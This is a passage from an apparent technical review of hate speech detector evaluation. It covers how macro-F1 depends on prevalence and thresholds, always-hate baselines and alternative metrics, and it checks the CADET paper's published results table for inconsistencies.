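The choice of formula can also change which detector scores higher. When Opitz and Burst made a classifier favour one class more strongly, the average of the class F1 scores fell from 0.49 to 0.48, while the F1 of the averages rose from 0.50 to 0.55. They recommend averaging the class F1 scores, and ask researchers at least to indicate which formula they used. But *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) found a formula in fewer than a quarter of 42 competition papers. One team in a 2023 competition trained and tuned its system without knowing that the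 organisers used the F1 of the averages.

### How prevalence changes the score

Let p be the prevalence of hate, r the detector's recall for hate and s its recall for non-hate. As shares of all posts, the hits are pr, the misses are p(1 − r), and the false alarms are (1 − p)(1 − s). F1 equals twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus the misses and the false alarms. This gives:

- F1 for hate = 2pr / (p + pr + (1 − p)(1 − s))
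- F1 for non-hate = 2(1 − p)s / ((1 − p) + (1 − p)s + p(1 − r))

Both formulas contain p, so macro-F1 depends on prevalence even if r and s stay the same. Balanced accuracy is (r + s) / 2, so it doesn't depend on prevalence. The table applies the formulas to a detector with 80% recall for hate and 90% for non-hate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial on evaluation scores, uses the same rates.

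| Prevalence | Precision for hate | F1 for hate | F1 for non-hate | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Macro-F1 falls when the prevalence of hateful posts is very low or very high, because errors on the common class outnumber the correct labels for the rare one. For example, among 10,000 posts at 1% prevalence, the detector finds 80 of the 100 hateful posts but also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

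A clearly worse detector, with recall of 75% on one class and 78% on the other, would get the same macro-F1 of 0.76 on a balanced test set as this one gets at 10% prevalence.

*We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) concluded instead that macro-F1 is robust to prevalence. The disagreement comes from its simulated classifier, which gives the right label with probability k and otherwise guesses each class as often as it occurs in the test set. On average it therefore flags the right number of posts, so precision equals recall in both classes. The two F1 scores are k + (1 − k)p and k + (1 − k)(1 − p), and their mean is (1 + k) / 2 whatever the prevalence p. A source-only model has no information about how common hate is in a new dataset, so the result does not carry over to it.

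To compare datasets with different shares of hate, Opitz suggests rescaling the confusion matrix so that every class has the same size. For the detector in the table, this gives 0.85 in every row. Rescaling removes only the effect of prevalence, so if the new posts are harder, r and s will fall, and the rescaled score will fall with them.

### What a detector that flags everything scores

A rule that labels every post hateful has r = 1 and s = 0. Its F1 is 2p / (1 + p) for hate and 0 for non-hate, so its macro-F1 is p / (1 + p). A rule that flags nothing has a macro-F1 of (1 − p) / (2 − p).

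Hate-class F1 can give the first rule a high score. If a detector flags a random share q of the posts, its precision is p and its recall is q, so its F1 is 2pq / (p + q), which rises until q reaches 1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves more generally that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by calling everything positive. Macro-F1 is harder to exploit this way. Opitz shows that random guessing can reach a macro-F1 of at most 0.5 in a two-class task, and only if the detector flags the same share of posts as are hateful.

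Comparing a reported score with these baselines takes a few seconds and can be very informative. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested several models, including BART, on four datasets. BART is an older language model that judges whether a statement such as "this text is hate speech" follows from a post.

| Test set | Prevalence | Always-hate rule: hate-class F1 | Always-hate rule: macro-F1 | BART: macro-F1 |
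|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | 55% | 0.710 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 24% | 0.392 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| HateXplain | 31% | 0.472 | 0.236 | 0.237 |
| HateCheck | 69% | 0.815 | 0.407 | 0.407 |

BART's scores match those of the always-hate rule almost exactly on all four, so it must have flagged nearly every post as hate. If the researchers had reported only hate-class F1, BART's score of about 0.81 on HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases, would have looked good.

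The baselines also help to judge large improvements. A small version of the open model Qwen flagged almost every comment in Measuring Hate Speech and had a macro-F1 of 0.220. When Paschalides and colleagues split the question into two, whether the comment targets people for an innate characteristic and whether it is abusive, the score rose to 0.578. This 36-point gain is the largest in their comparison, but flagging no comments would have raised the score by 21 points, to 0.43.

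### A gain from the threshold alone

Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, 300 of them hateful. A detector gives each post a score, and a researcher tries two thresholds on the same scores.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts found, of 300 | 90 | 210 |
| Harmless posts flagged, of 700 | 35 | 140 |
| Precision for hate | 0.720 | 0.600 |
| F1 for hate | 0.424 | 0.646 |
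| F1 for non-hate | 0.844 | 0.830 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.634 | 0.738 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.625 | 0.750 |

Macro-F1 rises by 10 points, although the detector ranks the posts in the same order as before. Balanced accuracy rises by even more. It is unaffected by changes in prevalence but still depends on the threshold, so reporting it instead of macro-F1 would not show where the gain came from. ROC AUC and average precision would be identical in the two columns because they depend only on the order of the posts.

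Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing a threshold for one set of scores, on 2,000 test cases of which 10% were positive. F1 for the positive class ranged from 0.515 to 0.738, and macro-F1 works out at between 0.70 and 0.85. If a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the best F1 also had the highest weighted error total, at 473.5 per 1,000 cases. The total was 274 for the rule with the worst F1, which was designed to find at least 95% of the positives. A platform that cares mainly about missed threats could therefore be worse off with the higher-scoring detector.

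The default threshold of 0.5 is rarely the best one for F1. Lipton and colleagues showed that if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. If such a detector's best possible hate-class F1 is 0.6, it should flag every post that scores at least 0.3. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5, so lowering the default will often raise hate-class F1.

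The best threshold also depends on the other posts in the test set. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 0.1 probability of being positive. Labelling it positive maximises F1 if it has the highest probability in its batch. But if all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best possible F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the item should be labelled negative.

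A threshold that suits the source dataset can therefore be a poor choice for a held-out one, even if hateful and harmless posts each have the same distribution of scores in both. If hate is rarer in the held-out dataset, a larger share of flagged posts are false alarms, and the threshold that maximizes F1 is higher. In simulations in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), this threshold rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 for a moderately good model as prevalence fell from one in a hundred to one in a million. Hate is far more common than that in all the usual datasets, so the best threshold should shift much less between them.

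Detectors also differ in how much their F1 depends on the threshold. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* plots F1 against the threshold for several detectors. Some keep nearly the same F1 over a wide range of thresholds, while others do well only within a narrow range. Two papers that use different thresholds can report very different scores for the same detector if it is one of the sensitive ones.

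### Adaptation that only moves the threshold

Researchers often adapt a detector to a new dataset and report the rise in macro-F1. Some adaptation methods can raise the score without making the detector any better at ranking posts by how hateful they are.

Changing the share of hate in the training data can raise macro-F1 without better detection. If a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the odds that a post is hateful equal the overall odds of hate in the training data multiplied by a factor that depends on the post. Retraining on data with 50% hate instead of 10% raises the overall odds from 1/9 to 1, which multiplies every post's odds by nine. A post that scored 0.10 now scores 0.50. The order of the posts stays the same, and the effect is identical to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. Real training won't follow this calculation exactly, but it could explain part of the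 gain that Antypas and Camacho-Collados found from pooling datasets, since they balanced the classes in the size-matched pool but not in the single datasets.

Another common method shifts a model's internal representations so that their average on the new dataset matches their average on the source dataset. If the final layer is linear and does not change, this adds the same constant to every post's score, which keeps the scores in the same order. Zhou and Wang (2026) proved in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that any transformation that preserves this order leaves the whole ROC curve unchanged. They warn that if such a method appears to improve the ranking, the cause must be a bug or leaked labels.

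Their experiments tested detectors of fake speech, but the problem is the same. A detector that was almost perfect on its source dataset still ranked recordings from another collection fairly well. With the best threshold for that collection, it would have misjudged about 11% of the genuine recordings and 11% of the fake ones. With the threshold from the source dataset, it rejected 79% of the genuine recordings as fake, and its balanced accuracy was 0.605. A correction that used no labels raised balanced accuracy to 0.756 without changing the ranking.

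A better threshold can therefore help users, even though the detector recognises fakes no better than before. But the correction can fail badly when one class is rare, because it treats the top and bottom quarters of the scores as examples of the two classes. On a collection where 96% of the recordings were fake, it made the detector accept every recording as genuine, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.50. A hate speech detector adapted this way could fail similarly on a platform where very few posts are hateful.

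A detector's scores can shift a great deal between hate speech datasets. When Shubeli and colleagues applied the BERT model they had trained on HatEval to about 7,000 posts from Davidson and HateXplain, its confidence was below 85% on every one. They compared adaptation methods by ROC AUC, so the gain from LLaMA's labels was a real improvement in how the detector ranked the posts. Macro-F1 at a fixed threshold might have given a different result. Shubeli and colleagues also point out that ROC AUC does not determine which threshold to use or how much hate the detector would then find.

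A researcher can check whether a gain comes from the threshold by comparing ROC AUC and average precision before and after adaptation. If macro-F1 rises and these don't, the threshold is the likely cause. Two different orderings can have the same ROC AUC, so the rank correlation between the old and new scores is also useful. If it is 1, the order has not changed and the whole gain comes from the threshold.

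The researcher can also compare the detectors at the same number of flags. If the adapted detector flags 350 posts in the example above, the researcher lowers the original detector's threshold until it flags 350 too. If both then find 210 hateful posts, adaptation has found no more than lowering the threshold did. If the adapted detector finds 230 and the original 210, the adapted detector has put more hateful posts among its top 350 than the original has. The researcher needs labels only to count the hateful posts among those flagged, not to set the threshold.

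Paschalides and colleagues used a third check, which was to give the original method a tuned threshold as well. They were testing whether asking a model several questions about a post works better than asking one. For the control, they kept the single question, chose the threshold with the best macro-F1 on 200 labelled validation posts, and applied it to the test posts. The table shows four of the nine comparisons. Jev is a commercial model, Laya is a small open one, and Qwen here is the version with 4 billion parameters.

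| Model and test set | One question | Several questions | One question, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev on DynaHate | 0.821 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Laya on HateXplain | 0.733 | 0.775 | 0.795 |
| Laya on Measuring Hate Speech | 0.695 | 0.732 | 0.696 |
| Qwen on DynaHate | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.718 |

The extra questions raised the score in the first three rows, but tuning the threshold (last column) at least matched each gain except Laya's on Measuring Hate Speech. Over all nine comparisons, the extra questions were significantly better than the tuned threshold in that one case and significantly worse in three. Tuning slightly lowered the score in two cases.

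The control uses labels from the new dataset, so its result is no longer that of a source-only model. To test generalisation, researchers can choose the threshold on validation posts from the source dataset and keep it fixed. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) does this for detectors of machine-written text, using one threshold per detector for all test sets. Macro-F1 then includes any harm from a badly placed threshold, and ROC AUC can show how well the detector still ranks hateful posts above others.

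Macro-F1 also depends on the rule for choosing the threshold. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) compares four rules, including one that picks the threshold at which a classifier assigns a label as often as the annotators did in the validation data. False alarms and misses are then equally common in that data, so precision equals recall and the two macro-F1 formulas give the same score. They are no longer equally common on a test set with a different share of hate.

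### What other scores measure and what they leave out

No single score covers both the quality of the ranking and the consequences of a particular threshold.

| Score | What it measures | What one cannot see from it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of each class | The share of hateful posts found and of harmless posts left alone | How many of the flagged posts are hateful |
| Balanced accuracy | The chance of a correct label for a post from a randomly chosen class | Low precision when hate is rare, and uneven recall |
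| ROC AUC | The chance that a random hateful post scores above a random harmless one | Whether the threshold in use is any good, and precision when hate is rare |
| Average precision | Precision for hate, averaged as the threshold falls and recall rises | Whether the threshold is any good, and how much of a change is due to prevalence |
| Matthews correlation | The correlation between the detector's labels and the annotators' | Which kind of error is more common, and how much of a change is due to prevalence |

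ROC AUC and average precision can differ greatly for the same ranking. Baygin and colleagues took one set of scores with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, then repeated each negative case 99 times, which lowered prevalence to 1%. ROC AUC was 0.866 in both versions, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Even 0.354 is far better than guessing, since a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.01 at that prevalence. Average precision can therefore be interpreted only alongside the share of hate in the test set.

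The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. It uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, while hate-class F1 leaves out true negatives. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms give an F1 of 0.90 whether the classifier also labels 10,000 negative cases correctly or none. The Matthews correlation is 0.899 in the first case and −0.100 in the second. The Matthews correlation still varies with prevalence. For the detector with 80% recall on hateful posts and 90% on the rest, it is 0.70 when half the posts are hateful, 0.56 at 10% and 0.23 at 1%. It is also undefined for a detector that flags everything or nothing.

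Opitz compares such scores by five properties. A score is monotonic if a correct label never lowers it and an error never raises it. It is class-sensitive if it can treat errors in different classes differently, and decomposable if it is a plain or generalised mean of one score per class. It is prevalence-invariant if it stays the same when a class changes size but the proportions of each kind of error within the class do not. It is chance-corrected if the score from random guessing has a known upper limit that does not depend on the dataset.

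| Score | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Score for guessing, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No | No | No fixed limit |
| Balanced accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Macro-F1, average of class F1 scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | At most 0.5 |
| Macro-F1, F1 of the averages | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.5 |
| Weighted F1 | No | Yes | No | No | No fixed limit |
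| Matthews correlation | With two classes | Yes | No | No | 0 |

Opitz lists the Matthews correlation as not monotonic, which is true only for tasks with three or more classes. With two classes, an additional false alarm lowers both the precision for hate and the recall for non-hate, so the correlation can only fall. The problem therefore affects a dataset with hate, offensive and normal labels, but not once a researcher has merged them into two.

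Balanced accuracy is the only score in the table with all five properties, but it can still hide a weak class. Opitz cites a 2017 tweet sentiment competition that ranked systems by mean recall over three classes. One of the two winners had a mean of 68.1%, with 87.8% in one class and 51.4% in another. The fifth-place system had a mean of 66.9%, but at least 64% in every class. A user who didn't know which class would be most common might well prefer the fifth-place system. When the only classes are hate and non-hate, it is easy to avoid this problem by reporting both recalls.

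### Macro-F1 or balanced accuracy

The main defence of macro-F1 is that it rewards correct labels on the actual test set. Opitz describes it as a compromise that is high only if a detector does well in both classes and flags roughly as many posts as are hateful. Its dependence on prevalence is an advantage if the test set has about the same share of hate as the platform where the detector will run. If hate is rare there, false alarms are a bigger problem, and the score should reflect this.

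Balanced accuracy does not change with prevalence. For the detector with 80% recall on hateful posts and 90% on non-hateful posts, it is 0.85 even at 1% prevalence, where only about 7% of the flagged posts are hateful. Readers can at least see that there is a problem from the macro-F1 of 0.54.

Balanced accuracy is lenient toward false alarms when hate is rare because it averages recall for hate and recall for non-hate. Each extra hit raises recall for hate by 1 divided by the number of hateful posts, and each extra false alarm lowers recall for non-hate by 1 divided by the number of harmless posts. At 1% prevalence, there are 99 harmless posts for every hateful one, so missing one hateful post lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. On a balanced test set, a miss and a false alarm count equally. A researcher who uses the score on both kinds of test set is therefore weighting errors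 very differently on each.

For some purposes, balanced accuracy is still the better choice. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing LLM judges, which are language models that label other models' outputs, for example as safe or unsafe. Developers use these labels to estimate and compare how often models misbehave. If a share x of a model's outputs is unsafe, and the judge has recall r for unsafe outputs and a false alarm rate f, it will label a share rx + f(1 − x) as unsafe. When two models differ by some amount in x, the shares labelled unsafe differ by that amount multiplied by r − f. This factor, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of any real difference between models.

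The same reasoning applies to researchers who use a hate speech detector to compare communities or to follow hate over time. With 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, the factor is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the true share of hate doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured share rises from 10.7% to 11.4%. Both measured shares are far too high, but the increase between them is 70% of the true increase.

In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, the judge with the highest macro-F1 is not the one with the highest balanced accuracy. The test set has 1,000 outputs, of which 83 are violations.

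| | Violations found | False alarms | Precision | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, which follows from their aim of comparing models. The better choice for moderation is less clear. A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation found. That trade-off is good if a missed threat would do serious harm, but poor if moderators are already overwhelmed.

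They also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, each with three judges and five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 61.7% for F1 on the violation class. The advantage over macro-F1 is fairly small and may differ for real judges, because the simulation drew each judge's recall and false alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges did worse than guessing. Their argument also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates for every model, which they acknowledge is false if the judge favours models related to itself. A hate speech detector often has very different error rates in different communities, so part of any difference it measures between communities may come from its own errors.

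Reporting recall for both classes helps readers because, as Opitz notes, they can use it to estimate precision at another prevalence, but they cannot work out recall from old precision scores. If only 1% of outputs were violations, about 5% of A's flags and 7% of B's would be correct. These estimates assume that recall stays the same on the new data. Recall often changes between datasets, so only labelled posts sampled from the platform itself can confirm these estimates.

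## A published cross-style gain, checked against its own table

CADET, the detector that Zhao and colleagues designed to ignore style, is a good case for applying these checks. They trained it on explicit hate, tested it on implicit hate, and reported an average macro-F1 of 0.81, a relative gain of 13% over the best earlier method. They presented the work at the Web Conference in 2026 with a full results table, and released their code and data, so readers can check much of the claim with a calculator. Their ICLR workshop version from the same year has the same table and claims. Nobody seems to have published a correction or an independent replication.

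### How CADET works

CADET is built on a causal account of how hateful posts arise. In this account, the writer's motivation, the targeted group and the style shape the text, and the context, such as a platform's moderation policy, influences all three. For example, strict moderation pushes users towards insinuation, so a detector may learn patterns specific to one platform instead of recognising hate. Zhao and colleagues treat motivation as what makes a post hateful, and style and targeted group as affecting only how the hate is expressed.

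The model tries to separate these factors:

1. RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, turns a post into a vector. Small networks derive four parts from it, one each for motivation, targeted group, style and context.
2. The hate classifier receives only the motivation part.
3. Other networks try to recover the context from the remaining three parts, and training adjusts the model so that they fail. A further penalty discourages overlap between the four parts, and a decoder has to rebuild the post from them so that they keep its content.
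4. Training flips the style part from explicit to implicit, or the reverse, and penalises the model if its hate prediction changes.

According to the paper's equations, the penalty in the last step would always be zero. The flip changes only the style part, and the classifier reads only the motivation part, so the prediction could not change. The code may work differently, for example by encoding the flipped post again before classifying it. The problem matters because Zhao and colleagues credit this penalty with the largest effect of any component.

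### Four datasets, two directions

Zhao and colleagues split four datasets (IsHate, the Implicit Hate Corpus, AbuseEval and DynaHate) into explicit and implicit posts, then trained on one style and tested on the other. *Implicit-Explicit Hate Speech Corpus (IE-HSC)* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for the released data, lists the size of each part and its share of hateful posts.

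| Dataset | Explicit, training | Implicit, test | Implicit, training | Explicit, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 10,928 (86.0%) | 9,673 (67.4%) | 38,689 (67.2%) | 2,732 (86.3%) |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 1,201 (72.8%) | 4,028 (35.5%) | 16,110 (36.2%) | 301 (70.8%) |
| AbuseEval | 2,353 (98.8%) | 2,060 (14.0%) | 8,238 (14.7%) | 589 (98.1%) |
| DynaHate | 8,823 (64.1%) | 6,021 (49.6%) | 24,084 (50.2%) | 2,206 (65.6%) |

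Most harmless posts are on the implicit side, from 79% in DynaHate to over 99% in AbuseEval. This lopsided division can make a cross-style score meaningless. The explicit AbuseEval tweets include about 28 harmless ones for training and only 11 for testing.

The AbuseEval part probably measures offensive language rather than hate or abuse. About 33% of its tweets are in the positive class, which matches the share OLID labels offensive, while Caselli and colleagues labeled only 21% abusive.

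The IsHate part also differs from the original dataset. Ocampo and colleagues had 29,116 posts, 1,238 of them implicitly hateful. The released version has 62,022 posts, about 32,500 of them implicitly hateful going by its percentages, while the number of harmless posts has hardly changed. The extra posts may be altered copies, which researchers often make to enlarge a small class, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain them. If they are copies, the test set contains far fewer independent messages than its size suggests.

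### Which F1 the table contains

Zhao and colleagues call their main score macro-F1. For BERT trained on explicit AbuseEval tweets and tested on implicit ones, they report a precision of 0.14, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.25. These cannot be averages over the two classes, because a detector with a macro recall of 1.00 labels every post correctly, so its precision would also be 1.00.

The numbers are consistent with scores for the hate class alone. BERT did no better than a rule that calls every post hateful. Because 14.0% of the test set is hateful, that rule has a precision of 0.14, a recall of 1.00 and a hate-class F1 of 0.25.

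CADET's row also seems to contain hate-class scores. On explicit tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, CADET has a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.89. If that recall were a macro average, macro precision would have to be at least 0.82 at this prevalence, which is above the reported 0.74.

### From explicit to implicit hate

If the scores are for the hate class, we can estimate how many harmless posts each detector flagged. The implicit test set from the Implicit Hate Corpus has about 1,430 hateful tweets and 2,598 harmless ones. CADET's recall was 0.78, so it flagged about 1,115 of the hateful tweets. Its precision was 0.80, so these made up 80% of the tweets it flagged. The rest were about 279 harmless tweets, or 11% of all the harmless tweets in the set.

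The same calculation for each test set gives the balanced accuracies below, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. The always-hate scores also follow from the shares of hateful examples in the released data.

| Implicit test set | Always-hate rule: F1 | BERT: F1 | CADET: F1 | BERT: balanced accuracy | CADET: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
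| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| AbuseEval | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| DynaHate | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

CADET did far better than the always-hate rule on every dataset. It found 67% to 95% of the implicit hate and flagged only 5% to 12% of the harmless posts. Its true macro-F1 would average about 0.86, so mislabeling the reported score as macro-F1 makes the result look weaker than it is.

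BERT's poor results are less informative, because it flagged nearly everything on three of the four datasets. The mix of classes in training is a more likely cause than reliance on surface cues, the explanation Zhao and colleagues give. A detector that depended on slurs should miss implicit hate, and BERT found 87% to 100% of it. BERT also flagged more when more of its training data was hateful. It flagged 63% of the DynaHate posts after training on data that was 64.1% hateful, 83% of the Implicit Hate Corpus tweets after 72.8%, about 98% of the IsHate posts after 86.0%, and all the AbuseEval test tweets after 98.8%.

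CADET's training corrected for this imbalance by using a sampler that balances the two classes and giving more weight to errors on the rarer class. Zhao and colleagues trained the other systems on the same splits with each system's recommended settings, but do not specify whether those systems got the same correction. Part of CADET's lead over BERT could therefore come from class balancing rather than from separating style from motivation.

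### From implicit to explicit hate

The results in the other direction are much weaker evidence, because the explicit test sets consist mostly of hate.

| Explicit test set | Always-hate rule: F1 | BERT: F1 | CADET: F1 | BERT: balanced accuracy | CADET: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
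| AbuseEval | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| DynaHate | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

CADET's best result is on AbuseEval, with a precision of 0.98, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.99. The always-hate rule would get the same three scores on a test set that is 98.1% hateful, so these scores are not evidence of skill. If they are hate-class scores, CADET must have flagged about nine or more of the 11 harmless tweets as hateful on average.

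The always-hate rule also has a slightly higher F1 than CADET on IsHate and the Implicit Hate Corpus. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, CADET found 89% of the hate but flagged about 76% of the harmless tweets, while BERT found 77% of the hate and flagged 47% of the harmless tweets. CADET has the higher hate-class F1 there, but BERT would have the higher macro-F1, at about 0.65 compared with CADET's 0.56.

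On IsHate, the large difference in F1 mostly reflects how readily each detector flags a post. BERT found about half of the hate and flagged 3% of the harmless posts, while CADET found 91% and flagged 43%, so their balanced accuracies are nearly the same. CADET's higher recall is useful where hate is this common, and its macro-F1 would be about 0.73, compared with 0.51 for BERT. But BERT might do as well with a lower threshold. Only the DynaHate results clearly indicate that CADET can tell explicit hate from harmless posts after training on implicit hate, and BERT does at least as well there.

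The AbuseEval result also affects the ablation study, in which Zhao and colleagues removed parts of CADET's training objective to see which ones mattered. They do not name the test set, but the full model's precision of 0.98, recall of 1.00 and F1 of 0.99 match only its AbuseEval scores. Every reduced version has a precision of 0.97 or 0.98, about what random flagging would give at this dataset's prevalence of hate. The versions differ almost entirely in recall, which ranges from 0.54 to 1.00, and a rule that labels every post as hate would match the best of them. Removing the style-flipping penalty lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75, but on this test set that shows only that the model flagged fewer posts.

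The ablation scores are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that every component helps. Removing the penalty for failing to rebuild the post lowered F1 to 0.86, but removing it together with another term left F1 at 0.99. Removing the training terms for targeted group and style gave 0.84, but removing three more along with them gave 0.94. Differences between training runs could produce this pattern.

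### Comparisons that do not fit the data

Several of the other systems have precision scores that are impossible on the released explicit test sets. The HateXplain detector (a model trained with annotators' explanations, not the dataset of the same name) has a recall of 0.42 on explicit AbuseEval tweets, so it found about 243 of the 578 positive tweets. Even if it had also flagged all 11 harmless tweets, its precision would be 243 / 254 = 0.96, but Zhao and colleagues report 0.44.

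HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive Reddit posts, has the same problem on this test set. So do PEACE and HateWATCH, two earlier causal methods by some of the same researchers, and ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google. (PEACE is not the PEACE 2.0 tool mentioned earlier.) On explicit IsHate posts, the precision of HateBERT, HateXplain and PEACE is also impossibly low.

These scores may come from other test sets or another formula. Some could be macro averages, in which case the table compares two kinds of F1. Oddly, precision is exactly 0.02 above recall in 15 of the 16 results for HateBERT, HateXplain, PEACE and HateWATCH on explicit hate. Zhao and colleagues do not comment on this pattern, and explaining it would require the systems' predictions.

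ShieldGemma's precision, recall and F1 are each the same in both directions on three datasets. On AbuseEval, for instance, it scores 0.25, 0.31 and 0.28 whether the test tweets are explicit or implicit. One set of results probably appears twice, or both come from a single test set. A precision of 0.25 is possible on the implicit tweets but not on the explicit ones.

According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, the system detects prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions. It is a small BERT-type classifier that needs no prompt. Its F1 is 0.05 or less on every dataset, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that prompt-based detection is unstable. But its failure on hate speech is expected, and is not evidence about language models used as hate speech detectors.

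The 13% gain does not follow from any obvious way of averaging the table either. CADET's average F1 on implicit hate is 0.815. The best single competitor, HateWATCH, averages 0.70, which would make the relative gain 16%. Taking the best competitor on each dataset instead gives an average of 0.7625 and a gain of 7%.

A smaller discrepancy goes in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues' text gives CADET's F1 on explicit AbuseEval tweets as 0.90, but the table has 0.99. The text also gives CADET's average over the four datasets as 0.885, which is correct only with the 0.90, whereas the table's figures average 0.91. By coincidence, the always-hate rule also averages 0.885.

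### The rewritten posts

CADET scored 0.76 on the 375 explicit tweets that GPT-4 had rewritten as implicit ones, compared with 0.68 for HateWATCH, 0.63 for PEACE, 0.56 for HateBERT and 0.55 for HateXplain. Zhao and colleagues call these scores macro-F1 as well.

The paper describes every scored rewrite as hateful. If so, CADET's 0.76 can't be an ordinary macro-F1. With no harmless posts to label correctly, F1 for the non-hate class is zero or undefined, and if it is counted as zero, macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5. If the scores are instead F1 for the hate class alone, precision is always 1 and recall is F1 / (2 − F1), so CADET would have found 61% of the rewrites and HateWATCH 52%. Alternatively, the test set may have contained harmless posts that the paper does not mention.

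Under the hate-class reading, a system that flagged every post would score a perfect 1.00. Zhao and colleagues did not include BERT or the three other general language models from the main table in this comparison. Those models often flagged most implicit posts, so they might have beaten CADET. The result still suggests that CADET recognises more insinuation than the four systems it was compared with, unless it flags more posts of every kind.

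### What a re-run could settle

The forward result, from explicit to implicit hate, is the best-supported part of the claim. Neither flagging everything nor the confusion over F1 can explain it. But the table is not enough to establish that CADET's separation of motivation and style caused the gain, which has at least three other possible causes.

Class balancing, described above, is one. Another is the origin of the IsHate posts. In the original dataset, 68% of the implicit hate and 42% of the explicit hate came from four collections that contributed no harmless posts. A detector could learn to recognise posts from those collections in the test set, whatever their style. This might help explain why CADET and HateWATCH both score above 0.9 on IsHate.

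The validation data could also matter. Zhao and colleagues stopped training when macro-F1 on validation posts stopped improving, but the released data has only training and test sets, and they don't say which style the validation posts had.

The evidence that CADET separates the hidden factors is also weak. In one of Zhao and colleagues' two worked examples, CADET correctly identifies immigration status as the basis of the attack, but with a probability of only 0.015. The style labels are uncertain too. IE-HSC has one style column that follows the original explicit/implicit split and another based on toxicity scores from Google's Perspective tool. The second column marks only 18% of the explicit AbuseEval test tweets as explicit. If the code trains the style part on that column, the model learns something closer to toxicity.

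The code is public, and researchers can request the data for non-commercial use. A useful re-run would include these steps:

1. Train CADET, plain RoBERTa, and CADET without the style flip on the same explicit posts, with the same class balancing, and use only explicit posts for validation.
2. Save every detector's score for every test post, then report recall for both classes, both F1 scores and ROC AUC, with the always-hate rule alongside.
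3. Divide the harmless posts evenly between the two styles and repeat the training and testing.
4. For IsHate, use only the original posts, and only from collections that contain both hateful and harmless ones.

If plain RoBERTa with class balancing matches CADET, the published gain came from the balancing. If CADET still has a higher ROC AUC, but loses that lead without the style flip, the case for its method becomes much stronger. Any detector's score on the AbuseEval test of explicit tweets would mean little until the harmless posts were divided in the new way. The rewrites would have to be released separately, since IE-HSC does not list them.

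## Data overlap, selection on test data and chance variation

Zhao and colleagues used four datasets for CADET, and one of them, IsHate, contains 617 posts from another, the Implicit Hate Corpus. They trained and tested CADET within each dataset, so this overlap did not put test posts into its training data, but it could have if they had trained on one dataset and tested on the other. A gain in held-out score can also be misleading if researchers used that score to choose the detector, or if the gain arose by chance.

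### Posts that appear in several datasets

Ocampo and colleagues built IsHate from seven older collections. Two of them, CONAN and Multi-Target CONAN, pair hateful messages with replies that argue against them.

| Collection | Posts in IsHate | Of these, implicitly hateful |
|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 10,638 | 110 |
| Stormfront | 10,502 | 173 |
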